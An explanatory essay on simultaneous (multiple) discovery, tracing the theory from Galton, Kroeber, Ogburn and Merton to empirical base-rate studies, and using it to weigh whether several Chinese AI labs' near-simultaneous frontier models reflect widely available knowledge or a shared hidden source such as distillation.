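# Simultaneous discovery as evidence about where technological capability comes from

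## Which Chinese AI labs succeeded at once, and what is in dispute?

Simultaneous discovery, or multiple discovery, occurs when two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery or invention. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each developed calculus in the late seventeenth century, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection, Darwin by the late 1830s and Wallace in early 1858. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called such a discovery a "multiple". Many historians and sociologists have taken multiples as a sign that the necessary knowledge was already in circulation, so somebody was going to make the discovery.

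In 2025 and 2026, several Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) companies working under American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips built large language models that came close to the best American ones. They did so within months of one another, which looks like simultaneous discovery. Some observers conclude that the knowledge needed to build such models is now widely available. Others suspect that the companies all drew on something they had no right to use.

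### The labs and their releases

The case centres on five labs. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup led by its founder Yang Zhilin, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. MiniMax, Yan Junjie's company in Shanghai, makes language models and video generators. Their main American rivals are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini).

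| Date | Lab | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 29 April 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3 |
| 30 September 2025 | Z.ai | GLM-4.6 |
| 6 November 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| February 2026 | Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba | GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 16 June 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.2 |
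| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 (preview) |
| July 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max |
| August 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 |
| 23 October 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| November 2026 | Alibaba, Z.ai | Qwen4-Max, GLM-5.4 |
| December 2026 | MiniMax | MiniMax M4 |

The dates for 2025 come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The November 2026 entries come from *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), a monthly review by China's state news agency, Xinhua, and the last entry comes from *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). Releases cluster in February 2026 and between mid-June and the end of July. Besides the five labs, Xiaomi, better known for its phones, also makes a competitive model. The five labs did not do equally well. Yan gave his own M4 50 out of 100 and blamed a shortage of computing power.

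### Weights, training and distillation

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous general collection, and so picks up language, facts and some ability to reason. In post-training, developers shape the model's skills and behaviour by showing it examples of good answers, or by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a post-trained version of K3, gives an idea of how much post-training can do. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work at a computer's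 command line, rose from 13% to 67%, while its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, rose only from 47% to 52%.

Most of the Chinese labs' leading models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights for download. The press often calls them "open source", but *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) explains that in AI the phrase refers mainly to open weights. Users can run these models privately and train them further. The strongest American models are closed, so their developers keep the weights and customers send the models questions over the internet.

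Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to produce similar answers. Labs everywhere do this with their own models, often to make a smaller and cheaper version of a large one. It becomes contentious when a lab covertly uses a competitor's closed model as the teacher. What counts as distillation is also somewhat unclear. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that even using a stronger model only to grade a weaker one's answers can count.

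### How close to the frontier?

The frontier is the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. Evaluators measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and usually combine many benchmarks into one index.

Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, publishes the Intelligence Index, one of the most widely quoted rankings of AI models. The day after Moonshot's announcement in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 57, third in the world behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44. Until then, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American executives and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

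K3 no longer ranks third. Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, and the same model scored 44 on the version used in October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks K3.1 Pro fourth on that version with a score of 55, three points below the 58 that Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*, gives for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. A December article, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), puts K3.1 Pro at 46 to 47, about 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. Another revision of the index would explain the lower score. Subtracting scores from different months is therefore unreliable, but on any of these figures Moonshot's best model went from about three points behind to at least ten within weeks.

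Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index in another way. It assumes that each model has a single underlying capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A statistical fit finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known results together. A hard benchmark that separates strong models thus carries more information about them than an easy one on which they all do well, and nobody has to choose the weighting by hand.

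On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that, through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. As an example of what "at once" means here, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 came out between September and December 2025 and scored 145.3, 145.1 and 144.6. The uncertainty on each score is several times larger than the differences between them. All three scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025.

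For 2026, Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones, which roughly approximates the national comparison because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. It found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, or eight index points, since January. Epoch AI also calculated that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months. The four-month lag suggests that the leading closed models were improving faster than their longer-run average.

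The US government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April, according to Axios, CAISI judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the fullest published comparison, rated that model on par with GPT-5.2, which is six months older, in general ability, and with Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, in cyberattack tasks. Z.ai had placed it higher, between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding.

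CAISI's results also show that the gap between the Chinese and American models depends on the test. On a public set of advanced school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, compared with 97.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 100% for GPT-5.5. Scores this close to the maximum can't separate the models, and public questions may also end up in training data. PortBench is a test that CAISI wrote and has not published. The model must rewrite a working program in a different programming language, and hidden checks determine the score. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8%, which is indistinguishable from GLM-5.2's score given the margins of error. The two Chinese labs' models therefore performed similarly on the private test too, but well below the American models.

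Kimi K3's results are similarly uneven. It ranked first in Arena's comparison of web-page programming, where users vote between models' answers. But in a simulated break-in to a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. These figures come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI.

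The gap in months can be measured in two ways. A backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands now. A forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. For K3, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's, the latter from preliminary results. The analyst prefers the longer figure because programming and agent tasks (in which a model carries out a series of actions by itself) make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is especially good at those. Looking forward, scaling01 expected Moonshot and Z.ai to need between eight and nine months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April.

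Both kinds of gap are measured from public announcements. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview in February, about six weeks before outsiders heard of it, and nobody outside the Chinese labs knows how long those labs have their own models before announcing them.

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary with the measure used. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a performance shortfall of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the figure at around 3%. These percentages don't measure how far behind the Chinese models are in time, since a few per cent on a hard test may represent months of work. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think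 tank, argued after K3's release that China had caught up. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months. The Epoch AI and CAISI figures support the more modest claim that several Chinese labs reached roughly the same level at roughly the same time, usually some four to eight months behind the best American models.

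### What the observers disagree about

One explanation is ripe knowledge, when the published ideas, tools and skills needed for a result are available to many capable teams. If AI had reached that state, the labs succeeded together for much the same reason that Newton and Leibniz did. Sagar Vishnoi of Future Shift Labs offered a version of this explanation to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, saying that breakthroughs now spread among AI developers worldwide far more quickly than a year earlier. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, credited K3 largely to the talent, infrastructure and resources Moonshot put into it.

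Others suspect that the labs drew on a source they concealed or used without permission, such as stolen trade secrets, stolen weights or covert distillation. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese labs of distilling their models, and that Beijing calls the accusations baseless. If several labs trained on answers from the same few American models, they might well improve at the same time, and their success would be poor evidence of what they could have done without those models.

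The public debate tends to leave out a third possibility, that the labs drew on a shared source open to anyone, such as a published paper or a downloadable model. The Chinese labs have published a great deal of both. Suppose one lab worked out a crucial method and published it, and the other four adopted it. Nobody would have stolen anything, but only one of the five labs would have made the discovery, so Merton's term would not apply.

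The three explanations differ on what would have happened without a particular paper, model or leak. If the knowledge was ripe, the labs would still have succeeded at about the same time without any one of these sources. If they depended on a shared source, open or hidden, removing it would have delayed or stopped several of them together. The answer may vary by lab and by stage of training. A company could pretrain a model by published methods and then use covert distillation in post-training, and the argument would be about how much each contributed.

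Opinions do not always follow country or employer. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that distillation can account for K3's performance, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, although OpenAI is among the accusers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Washington could impose sanctions over the alleged theft. Sanctions might widen the American lead if the Chinese labs relied on a hidden source, but would do much less if they did not.

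Anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi K3 because its weights are open, but the weights do not settle the dispute. According to the model's description on NVIDIA's website, the size of its training data and the methods used to collect and label the data are undisclosed.

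## Why have multiple discoveries been taken as a sign of ripe knowledge?

The idea that discoveries come when the knowledge behind them is ready is at least two centuries old. In *English Men of Science* (1874), the English scientist Francis Galton pointed to the electric telegraph, which had several inventors in three countries, and to the planet Neptune, which Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each predicted by calculation. Galton concluded that few discoveries are wholly the work of one person. He thought that vague ideas circulate in conversation and print, and develop until somebody slightly quicker than the rest sees them clearly.

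In the twentieth century, social scientists turned this observation into a general argument about where inventions come from. People use a version of that argument when they take the Chinese labs' parallel success as proof that the necessary knowledge was widely available.

### Kroeber on Darwin, Wallace and Mendel

In *The Superorganic*, the American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1917) argued against writers who explained the progress of civilisation by heredity. He granted that people differ in inborn ability, but held that the average is the same across large groups. Every age and country would therefore produce its share of gifted people, and heredity could not explain why a discovery comes in one century rather than another. He wrote that a hundred Aristotles born among cave dwellers would have done less for science than a dozen mediocre researchers of his own time.

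Kroeber's main example was natural selection. He argued that Wallace would have anticipated Darwin if Darwin had been born fifty years later, and that a Darwin born fifty years earlier would not have thought of the idea, or would have dismissed it, or would have been ignored. Kroeber was also sure that if both men had died young, others would soon have done their work. He named none of these others, and his only evidence for them here was that Wallace had made the same discovery so soon after Darwin.

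Kroeber made a similar case from genetics. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in 1865, and biologists took almost no notice. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak arrived at the same principles within weeks of one another. Kroeber maintained that the real date of the discovery was 1900, because only then could it have been made, although Mendel had made it 35 years earlier. By 1900, other biologists had become able to see its importance. Kroeber conflated the ability to make a discovery with the willingness to take it up, and only the ability to make it corresponds to ripe knowledge.

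Kroeber called the history of invention "one endless chain of parallel instances" and listed more than a dozen, including oxygen, photography, the steamboat and the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other.

### Ogburn and Thomas's list

Five years later, in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a much longer list, of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. For instance, four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, and in 1838 three measured the distance of a star by its apparent shift in the sky. According to the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, whether great men change history independently of social forces was one of the "great questions" that Ogburn had set himself early in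 life.

Ogburn and Thomas's own note on their list mentions only published histories, covering fields from astronomy and mathematics to psychology and mechanical invention, although the journalist Kevin Kelly (2010) writes in *Convergence* that the two sociologists combed through scientists' letters and notebooks. Where the histories disagreed, they followed the usual view, and they marked doubtful names and dates with a question mark. The list therefore depends on what historians of the time believed about who had discovered what. It also leans heavily towards science and mathematics, with only 13 entries in the closing group of practical mechanical inventions, such as the sewing machine and the typewriter.

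Some entries on the list are far from simultaneous. It credits a principle of hydrostatics to Archimedes in the third century BC and Simon Stevin in 1608, and a result in non-Euclidean geometry to Giovanni Saccheri in 1733 and Nikolai Lobachevsky in 1840. Ogburn and Thomas said that most of the widely separated dates had special explanations. Pairs like these show that more than one person was capable of the discovery, but they give little support to the idea that it was due at a particular time.

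Ogburn explained invention by three factors: mental ability, the existing stock of knowledge and tools, and social demand. Inventors are abler than most people, but he assumed that the spread of inborn ability in a population stays roughly constant over the centuries, so ability cannot explain the growing number of inventions. Demand alone cannot explain the growth either. People have always wanted faster transport and fewer deaths among babies, but for most of history they lacked the means. They could not build an aeroplane, for example, until they had an engine that was both light and powerful. This left the existing stock as the factor that determines what people can invent and when. Most inventions combine older ones, so Ogburn expected inventions to multiply as the stock grew and gave inventors more to combine.

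Ogburn and Thomas, whom Kelly quotes, asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" At least six men claimed to have thought of it.

The theory's weakness is that nobody can say beforehand when the stock of knowledge is complete. Ogburn admitted that he could not describe the conditions for an invention fully enough to predict when it would occur. He also believed that the wheel had probably been invented only once, although many peoples had rolling logs and animals to pull loads. He supposed that some further condition must have been present in just one place. That may be so, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the theory can then explain a single inventor as easily as several by supposing that the knowledge was ripe in only one place.

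### Merton's thesis

In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Robert K. Merton (1961) drew on about 260 cases and treated multiples as the normal case. He thought the discoveries to explain were singletons, those made only once, whereas most earlier writers had thought multiples were the oddity that needed explaining. He proposed that all scientific discoveries "are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on a University of Turku blog).

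A discovery with one known discoverer can be a multiple "in principle" because rivals who were close to the same result drop the work once it is published, leaving one name in the historical record. Merton cited scientists who had abandoned a line of research for this reason. According to the historian of science John Hedley Brooke, researchers' concern for priority also suggested to Merton that such singletons were "merely forestalled multiples".

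In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) described how scientists keep their early work secret, rush into print to establish a claim and quarrel bitterly over who came first. Eminent American scientists in one sample named rivalry as their most frequent motive after curiosity. One American information service for biologists aimed partly to spare researchers the distress of finishing a manuscript and then learning that somebody else had already done the work. None of this would make much sense if scientists believed that nobody else could make their discoveries.

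Unpublished work provided another kind of evidence. The English chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish kept many of his findings to himself, and after his death other people made the same discoveries independently. If he had published them, nobody would have needed to rediscover them, and they would have looked like the achievements of one exceptional man.

The evidence from Cavendish is stronger than the evidence from abandoned work because his successors finished theirs. A researcher who gives up after learning that a rival has published might have succeeded a month later or failed. The words "in principle" also protect the thesis from almost any counterexample, because a defender can always say that a singleton had unknown rivals.

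Merton still thought genius mattered. He defined a scientific genius as someone whose discoveries others would eventually have made, but who makes so many that replacing him would take a considerable number of lesser scientists. On this view, science would have reached Newton's results without him, but it would have taken longer and required more people. Similarly, a company's laboratory might develop a method a year before others would have found it.

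Merton observed that the theory of multiples was itself a multiple. His list of people who had stated it includes Thomas Macaulay, Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein, as well as Kroeber, Ogburn and Thomas. Ogburn, however, had read Kroeber and quoted his examples at length, so at least one apparent rediscoverer of the theory had learned from a predecessor.

### The argument step by step

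Put together, the reasoning of these authors runs as follows:

1. Two or more people made the same discovery.
2. They made it independently, without access to one another's work.
3. If the discovery had depended on one person's rare gifts, it would be very unlikely that anyone else made it too.
4. The discovery therefore depended mainly on what the discoverers had in common, which was the knowledge, tools and interest in the problem available to them. If one had failed, another would have succeeded.
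5. Discoveries of this kind are typical of discoveries in general.
6. Most discoveries therefore come when the knowledge is ripe, whoever happens to make them.

The conclusion has consequences for patent law. The American legal scholar Mark Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, notes that patents are supposed to encourage only inventions that others in the field could not have made. He argues that if simultaneous invention is common, patent offices should be granting very few patents, but the United States grants about 200,000 a year.

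The argument works only if the discoveries are the same, the discoverers worked independently and the cases are representative. Critics have disputed all three assumptions.

### Were the discoveries the same?

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that many of the inventions on lists of multiples share only a name. Ogburn and Thomas give five claimants for the steamboat, including Robert Fulton and the Marquis de Jouffroy, but "steamboat" names a whole class of machines. They had different engines and means of propulsion, and they differed greatly in how useful they were in practice.

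Ogburn and Thomas knew of the problem. They left out the circulation of the blood because the contributions of Andrea Cesalpino and William Harvey were too unequal. They included the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas and dust, crediting both Immanuel Kant and Pierre-Simon Laplace, though they conceded that Laplace's version was more scientific. Their total of 148 therefore depended on their judgement of how unequal two contributions could be and still count as a multiple discovery.

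The conservation of energy is the most closely studied example. Ogburn and Thomas listed five discoverers, all in the 1840s. In 1959 the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn counted twelve people who had grasped important parts of the idea within about two decades. But they had not all said the same thing. Some had measured how much work a given amount of heat can do, while others had speculated that heat, electricity and motion were forms of a single force. Later readers see one discovery because they already know the theory that scientists built from these pieces. The historian Yehuda Elkana went further and denied that this was a simultaneous discovery at all, because the supposed co-discoverers had worked on different problems and reached different answers.

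The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test in the 1980s. He argued that a person has made a discovery only if it is part of the central message of their work, the point they stressed and built upon. A passing remark does not count, even if it later turns out to be right. He applied the test to John Maynard Keynes's theory of employment and rejected the claim that the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and a group of Swedish economists had discovered it independently.

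Defenders of multiples reply that no two pieces of work are ever identical, and that it is enough for the discoverers or informed colleagues to regard the results as equivalent. Bell's and Gray's lawyers, for example, would probably not have fought over the telephone if they had thought the two men had invented different things. The management scholar Michaël Bikard has applied this standard on a large scale. As the economist Matt Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?*, Bikard treats two papers as reporting the same idea if later authors regularly cite them side by side in the same brackets. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The paired papers tend to have similar wording and to appear close together in time, often one after the other in the same issue of a journal.

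This answers Schmookler fairly well, at least for modern biomedicine, where specialists who know both papers treat them as interchangeable. It answers Kuhn less well, because authors who cite the two papers together are also looking back. Whether a discovery counts as multiple also depends largely on how specifically it is described. Fulton's exact boat had only one inventor, whereas "a boat driven by steam" had many, and under that broader description the argument shows only that someone would have built some kind of steamboat.

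The sameness problem is severe in AI because a benchmark score describes a model even more loosely than "steamboat" describes a boat. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, for instance, have nearly equal PortBench scores, but those scores do not show how either company trained its model, so they do not establish that the two companies made the same invention. A particular post-training method would be a better candidate for a multiple, if two labs each devised it without seeing the other's work.

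Ogburn recognised that people can reach the same result from different starting points. He cited the anthropologist Franz Boas, who pointed out that pottery may have developed from basketry in Arizona without doing so everywhere. If the Chinese labs reached the frontier by different methods, their work was not a multiple discovery, but their success would still suggest that there were several ways to get there and would be hard to explain by a single source. Methods that match in detail would strengthen the case that the labs made the same invention, but weaken the case that they made it independently.

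### Were the discoverers independent, and the cases typical?

The history of anaesthesia shows that the similarity of discoveries is closely connected to how independent they were. Kroeber was impressed that four Americans had discovered anaesthetics in 1845 and 1846 in ways "so similar even in details", but some of them knew one another well. The dentist William Morton had practised with Horace Wells, who tried nitrous oxide, and Morton took advice about ether from the chemist Charles Jackson. Ogburn and Thomas's list of discoverers of ether also includes Robert Liston, a London surgeon who first operated with it in December 1846, after news of Morton's demonstration in Boston had crossed the Atlantic. Crawford Long, who used ether in rural Georgia in 1842, has a much better claim to independence. Even hearing that something works can help a rival who hasn't seen the details, an influence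 that Kroeber later called stimulus diffusion.

In *Social Change*, a 1924 review of Ogburn's book of the same name, the psychologist Floyd Allport complained that Ogburn listed 148 duplicated discoveries but gave no list of unduplicated ones for comparison. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether multiple discoveries are the rule or a striking minority. *Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports that critics still object to the neglect of unduplicated discoveries and want more attention to chance, education and the individual creativity that the theory pushes aside.

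Ogburn had anticipated Allport's complaint. He argued that a list of singletons, discoveries made only once, would mean little because nobody has reason to invent something already widely known. He was right that the number of singletons does not refute the theory, but by the same reasoning it does not support it. We still don't know how many discoveries others would have made if the first discoverer had not. Later researchers have tried to estimate the rate of multiples and work out how many would arise by chance.

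Merton also pointed out a gap in the evidence that critics of the theory rarely mention. Historians usually know who solved a problem, but not how many others tried and failed. If three people made a discovery, it may have been within reach of any competent scientist, or three hundred may have tried and only three succeeded. Merton therefore wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which scholars had hardly begun to identify. One condition is that enough capable people work on the problem. He warned that if governments funded only one team to avoid "wasteful duplication", the problem might not be solved at all.

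A list of successful AI labs also leaves out the failures. Five Chinese companies near the frontier would be stronger evidence of ripe knowledge if six had tried than if sixty had, assuming the companies that fell short had comparable money and computing power.

### Was science bound to take this course?

Some writers go further and conclude from multiples that science and technology were bound to develop roughly as they did. In discussing this question, Clancy draws on the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who asked how differently life might have evolved if its history started again. Clancy imagines a parallel world in which human history took another path soon after our species appeared. Its people might have steam engines, railways and computers, or they might have technologies based on principles that would seem alien to us. The answer depends on how much early choices limit what comes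 later, which is known as path dependence.

Multiple discoveries are poor evidence that a discovery was inevitable. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, which suggests that this step did not depend on either man in particular. But they inherited the same European mathematics, so their case is weak evidence about whether mathematics had to reach calculus at all. In a 2021 article, the philosophers Luca Tambolo and Gustavo Cevolani rejected the inference from multiple discoveries to inevitability, despite its intuitive appeal.

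Kroeber's contemporaries made a related objection to his writing as though civilisation itself carried discoveries forward. In *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?* (1917), the linguist and anthropologist Edward Sapir agreed that knowledge tends to grow in a fairly predictable direction, but thought this was largely because the world it describes is fixed. Two chemists who isolate oxygen get the same gas because there is only one such gas to find. Sapir added that Kroeber had shrewdly taken his examples from science and invention, and would have found it much harder to make his case with religion, philosophy or art. Alexander Goldenweiser, an anthropologist who also replied in 1917, argued that every innovator leaves some personal mark on what later generations inherit (Savage Minds, *Responses to The Superorganic*, 2013).

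Brooke suggests that multiple discoveries have attracted some philosophers because they seem to support a simple picture of science, in which facts accumulate until the next theory becomes irresistible. But the same facts can lead people to different theories, as the discovery of energy conservation shows.

Sapir's point matters for engineering, where nature determines less of the result. The laws of physics limit what an engine can do, but they allow many designs. If there is only one good way to train a powerful language model, capable labs will tend to find it whether or not they copy one another. If there are many good ways and several labs choose the same one, their choice needs another explanation, such as a paper they all read or a secret that passed between them.

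Merton himself gave the main reason for caution. Scientists who make the same discovery far apart, he wrote, "are responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". They read the same literature, inherit the same methods and work on the same problems. When he called them independent, he meant only that they had not used one another's work. Their shared culture is what statisticians call a common cause, something that makes several events likely to happen together even though none causes the others.

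The common cause in Merton's examples was mostly public knowledge, and for published science that was usually a reasonable assumption. But a hidden source shared by several labs would also be a common cause, so the argument doesn't guarantee that the knowledge was public.

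## How often do rivals reach the same result without copying?

It is suspicious for five labs to succeed at once only if rivals rarely reach the same result on their own. To know how rare this is, we need a base rate, which is the share of discoveries of a given kind that two or more teams make independently.

Lists of famous cases cannot show how often rivals independently reach the same result because, as Allport complained, they leave out discoveries made only once. Fame also distorts the sample, because historians look hard for the rivals of famous inventors but seldom for those of obscure ones. As Clancy points out, such lists prove only that simultaneous discovery can happen. Other researchers have started with a whole population of scientists, proteins, papers or patents and counted the simultaneous discoveries within it.

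### Counting within a whole field

In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Of these, 63% said that somebody else had published a result of theirs first at least once in their careers, but only 16% said it had happened more than once. The risk on any single project was much lower. Only 1.2% said that a rival had already beaten them to the result they were currently working on. Clancy assumes that they were halfway through their projects on average and doubles the figure, to about 2.5% per project. That is compatible with the 63%, since a scientist who completes 40 projects at that risk has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

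Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, normally deposit a finished structure in the Protein Data Bank before publishing it. The deposit usually stays confidential until the paper appears. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records to identify cases where two teams had completed the same or closely related work before either result was public. They found such cases for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Their figure is probably the most reliable of these, because the records cover nearly every structure in the field and include teams that lost the race to publish.

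Painter and colleagues used new technical terms to track new ideas in evolutionary medicine. They built a dictionary of terms from articles published between 1991 and 2006, then recorded each new term that appeared from 2007 to 2011. A new term usually meant that someone had borrowed a concept from another field. Of the 3,488 new terms that authors used again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate is closer to 2% to 3%, because one author could publish two papers with the same term and be counted twice.

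Bikard identified 10,927 pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite side by side, from a database of 29.3 million papers. That is a rate of about 0.04%, but his method could detect a pair only if both papers had at least five citations and at least three articles with accessible full text cited them together. Nobody knows how many papers met those conditions. If one in a hundred did, the rate would be nearly 4%. Bikard explains in INSEAD Knowledge that the papers in some pairs are more alike than those in others, and he singles out three simultaneous discoveries that won Nobel Prizes in 1975, 1993 and 2019.

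The rate looks far lower for patents. Until 2013 the United States awarded a disputed patent to whoever had invented first, and the patent office settled rival claims in a proceeding called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares them with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, which gives a rate of 0.02% even if the rivals in every dispute had invented independently. However, an inventor who saw that a rival was ahead and never applied for a patent would not appear in these records.

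Clancy also made a more generous estimate using patents that examiners had cited when rejecting later applications as not new. Examiners had cited about 14% of a sample of 1.4 million patents in this way. Many of the rejected applicants could narrow their claims and still get a patent, so Clancy estimates that at most 8% of patents are reinvented within a decade. Some of these applicants may have known of the earlier patent and tried to adapt it.

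### Potter's major inventions

The writer Brian Potter obtained a very different answer by looking only at important inventions. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025), he took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and searched the history of each for rivals. He accepted three kinds of evidence:

- **Descriptions.** Somebody else had described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, patented a transistor in 1926 that he probably never built, two decades before Bell Laboratories made one.
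- **Serious efforts.** Somebody else had tried to build the invention on a sound principle. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded.
- **Successes or near-successes.** More than one inventor had a version that worked or almost worked, as Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle did with the jet engine.

By the broadest standard, 105 of the 190 inventions (55%) were multiples. Seventy-two (38%) had several successes or near-successes. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries. The rate of multiples varied little between types of invention, and Potter saw no clear change over the period.

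Potter left out efforts that looked like plain copying, but he generally accepted historians' judgment that two inventors had worked independently. Some of his multiples may therefore involve borrowing that nobody has documented. His sample also has no obscure inventions, and he doubts that anyone could assemble a sample of them, since few people write down who else was working on something minor.

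### Papers that displace the same predecessor

The largest search is by Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, who drew on more than 40 million journal articles. They looked for papers that had displaced an earlier one, in the sense that later authors cited the new paper and no longer bothered with the old. Their measure is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ),

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that the new paper has almost entirely replaced the work it built on. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and treated those that had displaced the same predecessor as multiples. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, for instance, both reformulated Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematical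 proof in the 1930s.

This method does not yield a base rate, because Li and colleagues searched 40 million articles and deliberately selected exceptional ones. A shared predecessor also does not prove that discoveries were independent. Li and colleagues count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as proposing the double helix independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, although Watson and Crick had seen X-ray results from Franklin's work. The paper's main contribution is to show how multiples are distributed, which bears on whether chance can explain them.

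### Why do the rates differ so much?

| Researchers | What they examined | What counted as a multiple | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Scientists' current projects, 1966 | A rival published first | About 2.5% |
| Hill and Stein | Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams completed closely related structures | 2.9% |
| Painter and colleagues | New terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduced a term in the same year | 5.6% |
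| Bikard | Biomedical papers | Later authors cite two papers as a pair | About 0.04% or more |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | US patents, decisions of 1998–2014 | Rival applicants in a formal dispute | 0.02% |
| Potter | Major inventions, 1800–1970 | Several successes or near-successes | 38% |

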